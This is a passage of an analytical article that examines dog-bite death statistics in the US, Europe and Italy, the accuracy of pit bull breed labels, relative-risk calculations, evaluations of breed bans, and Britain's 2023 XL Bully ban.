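The first row uses counts from Patronek and colleagues, and the other two use federal death records. The 2018 dog count dates from the end of 2016, and the 2021 count comes from the veterinary association's poster. If dogs lived twelve years, they would cause about one death per 220,000 dogs at the 2000–2009 rate and about one per 90,000 at the 2021 rate.

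### Testing the explanations

Growth in the dog population can explain only a little of the rise in deaths. Between the last two rows of the table, the number of dogs grew by 9% to 16%, while deaths rose by 131%. The added dogs would have to be at least eight times as deadly as the existing ones to account for all the extra deaths.

Langley and Kearney think the likely cause is the surge in pet adoptions during the pandemic and the extra time people spent at home. They did not test this, and the evidence is mixed. *The effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on pediatric dog bite injuries* reports that shelters arranged 9% more dog adoptions in 2020 than in 2019, a modest increase. Deaths were also higher in 2022 and 2023 than in 2021, although people were spending less time at home by then. Puppies that met few strangers during lockdown might have grown into more dangerous adults, which would fit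 the later deaths, but no figures here show this.

Emergency department visits for dog bites fell between 2016 and 2021, while deaths rose from 31 to 81. The fall in visits may overstate any real drop in bites, because some people with minor wounds probably avoided hospitals during the pandemic. Even so, deaths rose so much relative to visits that the typical attack must have become more lethal, or its victims more fragile, unless officials changed how they record deaths.

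Victims seem to be older than they used to be. Children under five made up 45% of deaths in 2000–2009, but Rosenberg & Gluck's *How Many People Are Killed by Dogs Each Year?* (2026) reports that people over 55 were the largest group in 2018–2023. Older people are less able to fight off a dog and more likely to die of their wounds. An ageing population may explain some of the rise in deaths since the 2000s, but it ages too slowly to have doubled them in three years.

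Changes in recording could matter more. If officials had started to record the five deaths a year they used to miss, the annual total would have risen by only five. But the official code covers anyone "bitten or struck by a dog", and the press seldom reports the death of an old person weeks after a bite. When Patronek and colleagues found deaths in the national data that the press had not reported, the cause was often one they had excluded, such as an infected bite.

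A comparison with press counts suggests that deaths other than maulings may now be a larger part of the official total. In the 2000s, a search that began with news reports found deaths the official data had missed. More recently, according to Iarussi and colleagues, the campaign group DogsBite.org recorded only 55 to 63 deaths a year for 2020–2023, while the official figures average about 92 a year for 2021–2023. Local newspapers may have missed some attacks, or officials may be coding more deaths that were not maulings. If the press count is closer to the number of people killed outright, deaths per dog have risen by 70% to 100% since the 2000s, rather than about 150%.

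The remaining possibility is that Americans now keep bigger or stronger dogs, which would make attacks deadlier without making them more frequent. That would fit the emergency department figures. Size clearly matters, since only 13 of the 256 deaths in the earlier study involved dogs that all weighed under 23 kilograms. But federal death records do not describe the dog, so they cannot be used to check whether the dogs people keep have changed in this way.

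### Europe and Italy

Deaths in Europe were rising long before the pandemic. In *Bitten or struck by dog*, Sarenbo and Svensson (2021) used official death records for 1995–2016 and found that deaths grew by several per cent a year. At 4% a year, deaths would more than double over that period. The researchers also found that growth in the human and dog populations could not explain the increase. In 2016 dogs killed 45 people, or 0.09 per million inhabitants, the same as the American rate in the 2000s. National rates ranged from zero to 0.45 per million, but one death can change the rate a great deal in a small country.

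Deaths in Italy appear to have risen more steeply. Iarussi and colleagues found 3.18 deaths a year for 2009–2025, compared with 1.28 a year in an earlier study of 1984–2009. But they found no clear trend within their own seventeen years. Their best estimate was growth of 3% a year, with a confidence interval from a 2% annual fall to an 8% annual rise. Over the whole period, that interval allows anything from a drop of more than a quarter to a threefold increase, so the study could easily have missed a real trend.

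An apparent jump between two studies, followed by little change within the second, may come from how the researchers searched for deaths. Iarussi and colleagues had no usable official data, so they searched digital newspaper archives and Google News and required two independent reports of each death. Deaths from the 1980s are harder to find that way.

Iarussi and colleagues suggest that a policy change may be responsible, because Italy replaced its breed restrictions in 2009 with rules that emphasise the owner's responsibility. However, the restrictions began only in 2003, so they were not in place for most of the period with the lower death rate.

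They also say that the dog population has more than doubled in a decade, citing the national registry, but other sources describe much slower growth. *Small Animal Veterinarians' Perceptions and Practices in Dog Aggression Prevention in Italy* gives about 9 million owned dogs, up from 6.9 million ten years earlier. *A 10-year retrospective analysis (2012-2021) of hospitalizations resulting from dog bites* reports stable numbers from 2014 to 2019, then an 18% increase in 2020. The registry may have grown partly because more owners registered their dogs. If Italy has 6.9 to 9 million dogs, its recent death rate is 0.35 to 0.46 per million dog-years, about the same as the American rate before 2019.

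## The pit bull label and the problem of breed statistics

The best-known American figures on which dog breeds kill people come from a list that researchers compiled by hand, because federal death records leave out the breed. *Breeds of dogs involved in fatal human attacks* (Sacks, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2000) covers 1979 to 1998. The researchers started with the Humane Society of the United States' registry of deaths and added cases found in newspapers and magazines. Two of the five authors worked at the CDC, two at the Humane Society and one at the American Veterinary Medical Association. They found 238 deaths with some information about the dog's breed.

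Pit bull types took part in 76 of those deaths (32%), Rottweilers in 44 (18%) and German shepherds in 27. More than 20 other breeds and types each took part in at least one, including the cocker spaniel and the West Highland terrier. "Pit bull" is a loose label that usually covers the American pit bull terrier, the American Staffordshire terrier, the Staffordshire bull terrier, and mixes and other dogs that look like them.

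The totals depend partly on how the team counted. It counted a breed once per death, however many dogs of that breed attacked, and counted a crossbred dog under every breed that people suspected in its ancestry. The paper gives two figures, about 60% and 67%, for the share of deaths in 1997–98 that involved pit bull types or Rottweilers. The difference seems to come from crossbreeds, since purebred dogs of those two types account for 16 of the 27 deaths and Rottweiler crosses for two more.

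The ranking also changed as breeds became more or less popular. Great Danes led in 1979–80 with three deaths, pit bull types led from 1981 to 1992, and Rottweilers led from 1993. Owners registered 272,273 Rottweilers with the American Kennel Club in 1983–1990 and 692,799 in 1991–1998, a 2.5-fold increase, while deaths involving purebred Rottweilers rose 5.5-fold, from 6 to 33. Some of that difference arose because many Rottweilers registered in the late 1980s were still alive in the 1990s.

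Sacks and colleagues concluded that fatal attacks appeared to be a breed-specific problem, since pit bull types and Rottweilers could not have made up close to 60% of American dogs. But they advised against using the list to justify breed bans, because officials often cannot establish a dog's breed with certainty, people who want a dangerous dog can switch to another breed, and deaths are too rare to be the main basis for policy on bites. They put deaths at less than 0.00001% of all bites, which is an arithmetic error. Their own totals of about 330 deaths in 20 years and 4.7 million people bitten in one year give roughly 0.00035%, which is 35 times higher but still tiny.

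### How often people get the label right

Breed counts depend on accurate labels, and most people label a dog by looking at it. In *Comparison of Adoption Agency Breed Identification and DNA Breed Identification of Dogs*, Voith, Ingram and colleagues (2009) tested 20 mixed-breed dogs from 17 places. Adoption agencies had named one or two specific breeds for 16 of them. DNA tests found a named breed among the dog's main breeds in only 4 of the 16, and did not detect at least one named breed in 14 of the 16. A poster by Voith (2010) describes a "Labrador mix" with no detectable Labrador. Its DNA pointed to St Bernard, Gordon setter, chow chow and golden retriever, at 12.5% each.

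The sample was small and may have been skewed. The National Canine Research Council acknowledges in its summary of the study that owners who already doubted their dog's label may have been more eager to volunteer. The team later showed one-minute videos of the same dogs to more than 900 people who worked with dogs, according to Faunalytics' *Comparison Of Visual And DNA Breed Identification Of Dogs*. According to the summary by Gunter, Barber and Wynne (2018) in *A canine identity crisis*, on average fewer than 30% of the viewers named a breed that the DNA test had found. Only seven dogs had a main breed that most viewers agreed on, and the test found no trace of that breed in three of them.

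These results concern mutts of unknown parentage, so they don't show that people fail to recognise a purebred Rottweiler. They also cover all breeds, and pit bull types might be easier or harder to identify than most. Olson, Levy and colleagues (2015) tested pit bull identification in *Inconsistent identification of pit bull-type dogs by shelter staff*. At each of four shelters, four staff members judged the same 30 dogs by eye, and a laboratory then tested the dogs' blood. DNA identified 25 of the 120 dogs as pit bull types, while at least one staff member gave that label to 62. The best assessor recognised 75% of the DNA-confirmed dogs and the worst 33%. Individual assessors wrongly called between 0% and 48% of the other dogs pit bulls. Vets did no better than their colleagues, according to Maddie's Fund (2016), an American animal welfare foundation.

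Two often-quoted figures from this study sound worse than they are. First, a third of the dogs without pit bull DNA were labelled pit bulls by at least one assessor. Four people judged each dog, so if their errors were independent, each would have to mislabel only about 10% of these dogs to produce that figure. Second, half of the dogs that staff called pit bulls lacked the DNA. If pit bulls were rarer, a larger share of the labels would be wrong, even if staff were equally accurate.

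Gunter and colleagues found much more accurate labelling in a larger study. Staff at a San Diego shelter used breed guides and recorded each dog's breed before the DNA results arrived. They gave a pit bull label to 87 of the 114 dogs that had at least a quarter pit bull ancestry (76%), and to 4 of the 270 dogs that had none (1.5%). Most of the dogs they missed were only a quarter pit bull, and staff usually called those Labrador mixes. They correctly labelled 92% of the dogs with at least three-quarters pit bull ancestry.

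Skill and definitions may both explain some of the difference between the two studies. Gunter and colleagues counted the American bulldog and the bull terrier as pit bull types, but the shelter study's definition did not list them. Staff who called a stocky bulldog cross a pit bull could therefore have been correct in San Diego and wrong in the other study. The San Diego result is also credible because it runs against the researchers' own advice that shelters should describe how a dog looks and behaves instead of guessing its breed.

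Even labelling this accurate is unreliable where pit bulls are rare. In a town with 10,000 dogs, 100 of them pit bull types, staff with San Diego's error rates would correctly label 76 of the 100 but would also label about 147 other dogs as pit bulls. About two-thirds of the dogs labelled pit bulls would be other types.

DNA tests are also an imperfect standard. Voith (2024) reports that the test her team used averaged 84% accuracy in first-generation crosses. The maker of the San Diego test claimed more than 90%. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Two Commercial DNA-Based Breed Identification Tests for Pit Bull-Type Dogs*, sent samples from 21 dogs in Taiwan to two companies. Both companies returned a result for 16 of the dogs, but they named the same main breed for only 8 of those.

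The two companies disagreed mostly about names. One never reported an American pit bull terrier and called such dogs American Staffordshire terriers, a closely related breed. Eight pit bull-type dogs had results from both companies, and both identified all eight as at least half pit bull type. The tests therefore seem able to recognise the broad group, which is enough for most breed statistics but not for a law that bans one of these breeds and permits another.

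A visual label can also be useful when it conflicts with the DNA. A small number of genes control much of a dog's size, coat and muzzle shape, so a dog can look like a pit bull without much pit bull ancestry. Its build may be a better guide to the strength of its jaws than its ancestry is. American laws that restrict pit bulls also tend to define them by physical features, so a dog without pit bull DNA may still legally be a pit bull.

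The breed label people give a dog can also depend on what the label will be used for. Hoffman, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Is That Dog a Pit Bull?*, asked American and British shelter workers to name the breeds of the same dogs. British workers often said "Staffordshire bull terrier" where Americans said "pit bull". Among workers in areas with breed laws, 41% said they would knowingly mislabel a dog of a restricted breed. If owners do the same, the number of bites attributed to "pit bulls" will fall after a ban even if the same dogs keep biting.

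### Turning a share of deaths into a risk

A breed's share of deaths (p) has to be compared with its share of all dogs (q). The relative-risk formula used earlier for unneutered dogs applies here too.

Pit bull types took part in 76 of 238 deaths, so p is 32%. But p counts labels, and some labels are wrong. If observers recognise a share s of real pit bull types and wrongly apply the label to a share f of other dogs, then the true share of deaths is

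True p = (labelled p − f) ÷ (s − f)

Staff in San Diego recognised 76% of pit bull types and gave the label to 1.5% of other dogs. At those error rates, a labelled share of 32% means a true share of 41%, because staff miss more pit bulls than they wrongly add. People who label a dog after it has killed someone may err the other way. Sacks and colleagues warn that they may be readier to name a breed with a reputation for aggression. If they recognise 95% of pit bull types but also give the label to 20% of other attacking dogs, the true share is only 16%.

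| Pit bull types' share of all dogs | Relative risk if every label is right | With San Diego's error rates | With labels biased by reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23 | 34 | 9.3 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The same count of deaths can therefore mean that pit bull types are slightly safer than other dogs or more than thirty times as dangerous. The bottom row is the least likely. At the two shelters that Gunter and colleagues studied, 27% and 31% of the dogs had at least one pit bull great-grandparent, but shelter dogs are not a sample of household pets, and many of those dogs would not look like pit bulls to anyone. Across most of the plausible range, pit bull types are involved in more deaths than their numbers would predict, though how many more is very uncertain.

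Real data on breed populations are hard to find. Blocker (2000), in *Dog Bite Rates and Biting Dog Breeds in Texas, 1995-1997*, estimated that pit bulls in San Antonio were five times as likely to bite as all other breeds combined, chow chows three times and Rottweilers twice. The city did not tabulate the breeds on its dog licences. The local breed data came from 17,000 dogs vaccinated against rabies through a pet store chain, 1% of which were pit bulls.

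If the fivefold estimate rests on that 1%, pit bulls accounted for only about 5% of the reported bites. If they were actually 2% of the city's dogs, their relative risk would be 2.5, and at 5% they would have no excess risk. The vaccination figures could easily be too low. Nearly half of the dogs in the state's severe bite reports for 1998 had not been vaccinated against rabies in the previous year, so a count of vaccinated dogs leaves out many dogs that bite. If pit bull owners were less likely than others to vaccinate, or gave the store a different breed name, the estimated risk is too high.

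### Newspapers, journals and campaigners

Press coverage can distort the counts as well. If editors find a pit bull attack more newsworthy than a collie attack, a newspaper search will find a larger share of the pit bull attacks. Sacks and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that their method finds only 74% of fatal attacks. They also left out about 90 known deaths for lack of breed information. By those figures, the 238 deaths are only about 54% of the true total.

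Even so, selective coverage cannot easily explain the whole excess. If pit bull types were involved in none of the missing deaths, the most extreme bias possible, their share of deaths would fall from 32% to 17%. Their relative risk would still be nearly 4 if they made up 5% of all dogs. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for these figures than missing stories. For non-fatal attacks, missing stories are probably the bigger problem, because newspapers cover so few of the millions of bites each year that a tally of their reports mostly reflects what editors choose to print.

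Arluke and colleagues argued in 2018 that medical papers on dog bites exaggerate the danger. The figure for emergency visits that *American Family Physician* had to withdraw is a clear example. But the error in the 2000 paper made deaths look far rarer than they are.

Campaigners produce or pay for much of the data that people cite about breeds. DogsBite.org, which favours breed restrictions, compiles its own lists of deaths. The National Canine Research Council, which opposes restrictions, helped to pay for the study of 256 deaths. It discloses in a footnote to *How Long Before We Discard Visual Breed ID?* (2016) that it also part-funded one of the projects cited there. Supporters of bans have a reason to accept breed labels at face value, and opponents have a reason to quote the studies in which labels were least accurate. In the few deaths where the study of 256 could establish the breed,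 the dogs came from about 20 breeds. A few of those breeds could still have caused most of the deaths, so the variety does not show that breed is irrelevant, though opponents of bans can cite it as evidence.

### Frequency and severity

Pit bull types could bite no more often than other dogs and still cause more deaths if their bites do more damage. Westgarth and Tulloch make a similar argument about dogs in general in *Dog attacks on adults are rising*. They say the breeds people report for biting in a region are the most popular breeds there, but the dogs in fatal attacks are mostly large and powerful.

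Texas records give some support to the idea that large dogs may bite less often but hurt people more when they do. Blocker cites a comparison for 1992–1994 in which German shepherds' share of severe bites was about four times their share of vaccinated dogs, and the ratio for Labradors was 2.7. Yet in San Antonio's register of all reported bites for 1995–1997, both breeds were less likely to bite than other dogs. The evidence is rough because reporting to the severe bite register was voluntary and fewer than half of the state's counties contributed.

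Pit bulls accounted for perhaps 5% of reported bites in San Antonio in the mid-1990s, and for 16 of the 78 dog-bite deaths (21%) on the national list for 1993–1998. One city doesn't represent the whole country well, but a gap that wide suggests that pit bull types account for a larger share of more severe injuries.

Size alone probably does not explain the severity of pit bull bites. Breed standards collected by Yang and colleagues put male American pit bull terriers at 16 to 27 kg and male American Staffordshire terriers at 25 to 32 kg, which makes them medium-sized, though many mixes are heavier. The way they bite may matter more. People once bred their ancestors to bait bulls and fight other dogs, which would have favoured dogs that grip, shake and don't let go. Such a bite tears flesh, while a snap of equal force may leave only punctures.

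Surgeons at several American hospitals have published case series of bite patients in which pit bull types account for many of the severe injuries. Researchers can use these series to compare the wounds that different breeds inflict, but not to estimate how often pit bulls bite, because the hospitals do not know how many pit bulls live nearby.

Comparing the severity of bites by breed requires accurate labels and a fair sample of bites, and hospitals have neither. The patient or a relative usually reports the breed, and may be more inclined to say "pit bull" when the wound is terrible. People with minor bites mostly stay at home, so a hospital may treat a nip from an alarming dog but never the same nip from a spaniel. That would make pit bull wounds look milder on average, while biased labelling would make them look worse. Gunter and colleagues report that an Irish study found no difference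 in severity between bites by legally restricted breeds and bites by other breeds, but the restricted group is defined by law, not by how the dogs bite.

To judge how reliable domestication is, we need to know whether a breed's extra harm comes from more bites or from worse ones, though the difference hardly matters to a parent choosing a dog. If pit bull types kill more people because they have stronger jaws and a firmer grip, the extra deaths are not evidence that they are more willing to bite than Labradors.

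## Breed bans before 2023

Breed-specific legislation bans or restricts dogs by breed or type, whatever the individual dog has done. Many governments have adopted it on the reasoning that if pit bull types cause more than their share of severe injuries, removing them should reduce those injuries. *Evaluating the prevalence and effectiveness of breed-specific legislation*, a systematic review, confirmed that 945 of 1,144 listed local ordinances had not been repealed. It found only five studies of whether such laws work, of which three reported some effect and two reported none. The review graded the evidence as very low in quality, and the studies were too different to combine.

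### Before and after the law

Researchers have published before-and-after rates for several places with breed laws.

| Place | Law | What is counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odense, Denmark | 13 breeds banned, 2010 | Emergency visits per half-year | 102.8 | 87.4 | −15% |
| Aragon, Spain: towns and villages | Dangerous dog rules 1999, breed list 2002 | Treated bites per 100,000 people a year | 71.8 | 73.0 | +2% |
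| Aragon, Spain: regional capital | Same | Same | 18.6 | 9.3 | −50% |
| Catalonia, Spain | Same, plus regional rules | Hospital admissions per 100,000 people a year | 1.80 | 1.11 | −38% |
| Winnipeg, Canada | Pit bull types banned, 1990 | Hospital admissions per 100,000 people a year | 2.93 | 2.81 | −4% |

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the law. Nilson, Damsager and colleagues tried to estimate that for Odense in *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (2018). They used data on 2,622 bites from 2002 to mid-2015, and forecast the years after the ban from the years before it. Bites in private places were 7.5% below the forecast and bites in public places were 22% above it, but the uncertainty intervals were very wide, from −49% to +56% in private and from −36% to +105% in public.

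Denmark ordered owners of two of the banned breeds to have their dogs put down. Dogs of the other banned breeds could live out their lives but had to wear a muzzle and a lead in public, so the law should have reduced bites fastest in public places. In a simple before-and-after comparison, however, bites fell 18% in private places and only 6% in public ones, which suggests that something other than the ban was reducing them.

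Nilson and colleagues conclude that the law seems to have had no effect, which goes further than their data allow. A ban that cut bites at home by a third would fit their intervals. By their own estimate, detecting a 10% fall would take 20 years of data in one setting and 54 in the other. (They attach the longer period to private places, but public places had fewer bites, so they have probably swapped the two.)

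Catalonia had the largest statistically significant fall, and Villalbí, Cleries and colleagues tentatively credit the law for it in *Decline in hospitalisations due to dog bite injuries in Catalonia, 1997–2008*. People could keep listed breeds if they had a licence, insurance, a psychological certificate and a clean criminal record, and muzzled and leashed their dogs in public. The same rules covered dogs of a certain build and any dog that a vet had declared dangerous because of past aggression. All dogs had to be identifiable, and owners were responsible for what their dogs did. Barcelona imposed 1,400 to 1,700 minor fines a year on dog owners, many for letting dogs off the lead, but had licensed only 880 potentially dangerous dogs by 2008. If the rules prevented injuries, pressure on all owners may have mattered more than the breed list. However, the study had no comparison region, and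 admissions fell gradually over the whole period.

Aragon, which borders Catalonia, had the same national law. Rosado, García-Belenguer and colleagues, in *Spanish Dangerous Animals Act*, studied 4,186 treated bites from 1995 to 2004 and found no significant effect of the law. The bite rate in the regional capital halved, but the data covered few years and the rate varied a lot between them. Rosado and colleagues accept that a longer study might have confirmed a fall there. They also note that the number of vaccinated dogs rose sharply just before the law and that publicity may have led people to report more bites, either of which could hide a real improvement.

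The two Spanish results are compatible. Muzzles on powerful dogs might prevent the worst injuries while hardly changing the total number of bites, which would lower admissions in Catalonia but not treated bites in Aragon. Admissions might also have fallen for reasons unrelated to dogs. The law covered all of Spain, so neither study could test these explanations by comparing its region with a Spanish region where the law did not apply.

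Ireland and the Netherlands provide even less data for comparison. Ireland restricted 11 breeds in 1998, including the German shepherd, and hospital admissions for dog bites kept rising over the next 15 years, according to Faunalytics' *Breed-Specific Legislation And Bite Injury Severity*. Ó Súilleabháin's 2015 study of Irish admissions covers 1998 to 2013, so it has no data from the years before the law. Admissions might have been rising faster before 1998, and adult admissions in England rose over a similar period.

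The Dutch government banned pit bulls for 15 years and repealed the ban near the end of 2008, after commissioning a study of it, according to the National Canine Research Council's *World-Wide Failure of Breed Specific Legislation*. Enforcement had been slow. Deciding whether a dog was a pit bull was subjective and often led to a dispute with the owner while the dog was held in custody. The main published study, by Cornelissen and Hopster (2010), looked at bites at one point in time, so it could not measure a change. Such a survey is also hard to interpret, because few pit bull bites during a ban could mean either that the ban is unnecessary or that it is working.

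### Comparing towns with and without a ban

Winnipeg banned pit bull types in 1990, and 15 other communities in the Canadian province of Manitoba followed by 2006. The rest of the province had no ban, so researchers could compare places with and without one. In *Effectiveness of breed-specific legislation in decreasing the incidence of dog-bite injury hospitalisations*, Raghavan, Martens and colleagues counted 838 hospital admissions for dog bites from 1984 to 2006. The rate was 3.47 per 100,000 people a year without a ban and 2.84 with one, a statistically significant difference.

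But the comparison is mostly between a city and the countryside. Winnipeg accounts for 93% of the admissions under a ban. Places that never had a ban account for 72% of the other admissions, and nearly all of those places are rural, and rural areas have higher admission rates. Within the communities that passed bans, the rate fell only from 3.14 to 2.84, which could easily be due to chance.

Raghavan and colleagues also compared Winnipeg with Brandon, the province's second city, which had no ban. Winnipeg's admission rate was 1.29 times Brandon's before the ban and 1.10 times afterwards. Since Winnipeg's own rate barely changed, most of the change in the ratio must have come from a rise in Brandon's rate. Brandon had only 24 admissions in 23 years, and the published ratios imply that about 6 came before Winnipeg's ban and 18 after it. If one of those 18 people had been bitten before the ban,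 Winnipeg's raw rate would have risen relative to Brandon's. The paper gives a confidence interval of 1.29 to 1.29 for the first ratio, which is far too narrow for a comparison that depends on so few patients.

As a sensible check, Raghavan and colleagues also tracked rabies injections, which doctors give after a bite from any animal that might be infected. A pit bull ban should hardly affect these injections, yet among people under 20, Winnipeg's rate relative to Brandon's rose by 23%, from 0.66 to 0.81. The study's strongest evidence for the ban is that admissions in the same age group fell by 28% relative to Brandon's, from 1.28 to 0.92. That evidence is weak, because the injection rate shifted by nearly as much.

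The newest evaluation outside Britain is *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* (2024). More than 70 Missouri municipalities have passed breed laws. The researchers used population, housing and dog ownership to estimate how likely each town was to have such a law, then compared emergency visits in 2010–2015 between towns with and without breed laws that had similar estimates. The National Canine Research Council cites the study as evidence that breed laws have no impact on public safety and reports that more than a dozen Missouri communities have repealed theirs. Both researchers work for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which opposes these laws.

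Matching can remove only the differences researchers have measured. A town may pass a breed law because it has had a run of serious attacks. If the towns with the worst records passed laws that worked, their rates might fall to the same level as other towns', and the study would find no effect.

Towns also enforce the same rules differently. *Animal control measures and their relationship to the reported incidence* (2013) compared 36 Canadian municipalities and found that the share of dogs with licences ranged from 4% to 75%, and the number of tickets officers issued ranged from 0.1 to 83 per 10,000 people. Dog owners in two towns with identical bans could therefore have very different incentives to be careful.

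### Too few dogs and too few severe bites

A ban's effect on the total number of bites would be hard to detect even in a perfect evaluation. In Aragon, the listed breeds caused 2.4% of bites before the law, among the roughly half of bites with a recorded breed. If the law had removed all those dogs and nobody had replaced them, bites would have fallen by 2.4%. Researchers would need about 27,000 bites before the law and 27,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small. Odense's hospital treats about 200 bites a year, so a study there would need records from roughly 130 years before a law and 130 years after it.

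The listed breeds don't seem to have been much worse than other dogs at this level of injury. They made up 4.2% of registered dogs in Aragon's three main cities and 5.3% of the biting dogs of known breed there in 2000–2004, a difference based on only 12 bites. The German shepherd, which was not on the list, was the only breed with a significant excess of bites.

Severe injuries are the better target for a ban, but they are rare. One estimate for the Netherlands in 2007–2008 was 136,000 bites a year, of which about 300, or one in 450, led to a hospital admission. Bans that let owners keep their existing dogs take a decade or more to reach full effect, and other laws, habits and hospital practices can change in that time.

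### The number needed to ban

Patronek, Slater and Marder (2010), in *Use of a number-needed-to-ban calculation to illustrate limitations of breed-specific legislation*, estimated the largest effect a breed ban could have, which avoided the problem of measuring its actual effect. A drug's number needed to treat is the number of patients who must take it for one of them to avoid a bad outcome, and it equals 1 divided by the reduction in risk per patient. The number needed to ban applies the same calculation to dogs. All three researchers worked at a Boston animal shelter organisation, and Patronek also led the study of 256 deaths.

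Suppose dogs cause N injuries a year in a country with D dogs, a share q of them belong to the banned type, and each of those is k times as likely as another dog to cause an injury. Then the yearly risk from an ordinary dog is

r = N ÷ (D × (1 − q + qk))

The risk from a dog of the banned type is k × r. If each owner replaces a banned dog with an ordinary one, the risk falls by (k − 1) × r, so

Number needed to ban = 1 ÷ ((k − 1) × r)

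In 2008 Americans made 333,235 emergency visits for dog bites and owned 77.5 million dogs. If pit bull types are 5% of dogs and twice as likely as others to cause a visit, they cause 0.82 visits per 100 dogs a year and other dogs cause 0.41. Replacing 100 pit bull types with other dogs would then prevent 0.41 visits a year, so preventing one visit a year would take about 240 replacements.

The table below applies the same calculation to rarer injuries, using the 2.5% of emergency patients admitted to hospital in 2008 and the average of about 26 deaths a year in the 2000s.

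| Injury | Per year | Number needed to ban if pit bull types are twice as dangerous | Number needed to ban if they are nine times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit | 333,235 | 240 | 41 |
| Hospital admission | 8,300 | 9,800 | 1,600 |
| Death | 26 | 3.2 million | 530,000 |

Each figure is the number of dogs that owners must replace to prevent one such injury per year. Patronek, Slater and Marder made their own calculations for emergency visits, hospital admissions and reconstructive surgery. The numbers were very high, and they concluded that bans were impractical.

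### A ban aimed at deaths and maimings

Supporters of bans can reply that counting every bite alike misses the purpose of the law. AVMA's *The dangerous dog debate* (2017) describes breed laws as aimed at the breeds that people believe cause the most serious attacks. If pit bull types bite about as often as other dogs but do far more damage, their relative risk will be close to 1 for emergency visits and much higher for deaths. Their relative risk for deaths is about 9 if they are 5% of American dogs and every breed label on the 1979–1998 list is right. Under those assumptions, replacing all 3.9 million of them would prevent about 7 of the 26 deaths a year.

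This is a good reply to the studies of Odense, Aragon and Missouri, which counted mainly minor injuries and could have missed such a benefit. A small country could not detect it by counting deaths either. At the European rate of 0.09 deaths per million people a year, dogs kill about one person in Denmark every two years, so confirming a fall of that proportion would take over 300 years of records both before and after the law.

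The reply is weaker against the number needed to ban, because that method works for any injury and Patronek, Slater and Marder applied it to severe ones. Even at nine times the risk, owners would have to replace 530,000 dogs to prevent one death a year, because fatal attacks are rare for every type of dog.

Whether replacing 530,000 dogs to prevent one death a year is worthwhile depends on the cost per dog. If a government would spend $10 million to prevent a death, preventing deaths justifies the ban only if it costs owners less than about $19 per dog per year. Owners might accept that if they only had to choose a different puppy, but not if officials put down their healthy dog. If pit bull types were nine times as likely as other dogs to put someone in hospital, the replacements would also prevent about 330 admissions a year, which might matter as much as the death.

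Both columns of the table assume that officials remove the right dogs. At the San Diego shelter's error rates, two-thirds of the "pit bulls" in the invented town were other types, so a ban there would have to replace roughly three times as many dogs for the same benefit. If reputation biased the labels on the dogs that killed people, the relative risk would be 3.6 instead of 9, and preventing one death a year would mean replacing about 1.3 million dogs.

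## The XL Bully and the British ban

A breed ban is most likely to save lives when a small group of dogs causes a large share of the deaths. By 2023 the XL Bully, a large, heavily muscled dog, seemed to fit that description in Britain. The government banned it, and since 1 February 2024 nobody in England and Wales may keep one without a certificate of exemption.

### The 1991 Act and the dog that came after it

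The ban extends the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which Parliament passed after a series of serious attacks. According to *Support for XL Bully owners*, a guide from the pet charity Woodgreen, the Act lets the government ban any type that appears to be descended from fighting dogs. The first banned types were the pit bull terrier, the Japanese tosa, the dogo Argentino and the fila Brasileiro.

Politics probably influenced which dogs the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 banned. Westgarth and Tulloch note that Kenneth Baker, the home secretary responsible for the Act, wrote in his autobiography that a ban on Rottweilers, Dobermanns and German shepherds would have "infuriated" the middle classes. Rottweilers were left out, although two of them had killed an 11-year-old girl in Scotland two years before the Act.

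Under other parts of the Act, an owner commits an offence if a dog of any breed is dangerously out of control, in public or at home. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, according to the environment department's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026). The dog does not have to hurt anyone if people had good reason to fear it would, according to the Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*. British law could therefore already punish the owner of any dog that attacked, and a ban adds rules for dogs that have done nothing.

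The XL Bully is the largest variety of the American Bully, which breeders developed from the pit bull. Westgarth and Tulloch say it can weigh up to 60 kg, more than twice the top weight in the breed standard for the American pit bull terrier. They argue that banning a breed only makes room for new varieties, as the 1991 pit bull ban did. If they are right, that ban helped create a market for a heavier dog.

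The XL Bully has grown popular in Britain since 2014, according to *XL Bully Dog Exemption*, an article on the commercial pet site Kinship. Breeding surged during the pandemic, and the BBC reports that many of the new breeders knew little about genetics, health screening or temperament. UK breeders who do not advertise a business need a licence only if they breed three or more litters in a year and sell any of the puppies, so much of this breeding could go on without inspection.

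### The decision to ban

Press, police and court reports describe 24 deaths from dog attacks in the UK from 2021 to 2023. In 11 of them the reports name an XL Bully or a cross, although in three of these the dog's type or its part in the death is uncertain. Some of the dogs were new to their homes. A family in St Helens had owned one for a week when it killed their 17-month-old daughter. In Fareham, a man had been playing roughly with a 52 kg dog that his friend had bought the day before when it killed him.

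In September 2023 an XL Bully cross attacked an 11-year-old girl in Birmingham and then a man who tried to escape into a petrol station. News of the attack spread widely online, and the home secretary, Suella Braverman, soon announced plans for a ban. The same month, two XL Bullies jumped from a window in Staffordshire and killed a man in a neighbour's garden, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the type would join the banned list, according to Countryfile's *Two years on*. The experts MPs questioned on 18 October included Lawrence Newport, a law lecturer who had campaigned for the ban, and Samantha Gaines of the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity that opposed it (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Pet Welfare and Abuse*, 2023).

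Officials then had to define a dog that the Royal Kennel Club does not recognise as a breed. Defra published its *Official definition of an XL Bully dog* on 31 October 2023 for courts and the police officers who identify banned dogs. An adult male must stand at least 20 inches (51 cm) at the withers, the top of the shoulders, and a female at least 19 inches (48 cm). The dog must also have a heavy, broad head and a muscular body that suggests "great strength and power for its size", according to *Applying the XL Bully breed type conformation standard*. Dogs are classified by appearance, regardless of DNA or parentage.

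Because the definition is based on size, a male that stops growing at 50 cm is legal, while his 51 cm brother may not be. The smaller American Bullies, which breeders call Pocket, Standard and Classic, are also legal. Newspapers soon reported that owners could not tell whether their dogs were covered by the ban. In *Coverage of XL Bully definition* (2023), Defra replied that it had produced the definition and guidance to help them decide.

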